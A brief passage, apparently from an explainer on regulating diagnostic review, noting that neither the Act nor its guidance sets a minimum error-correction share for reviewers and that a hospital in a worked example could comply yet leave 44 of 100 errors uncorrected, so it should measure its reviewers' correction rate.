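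Neither the Act nor the guidance sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must correct. The hospital in the example could comply with both and still leave 44 of its 100 errors uncorrected, so it needs to measure its own reviewers' correction rate on cases whose diagnosis later became certain.
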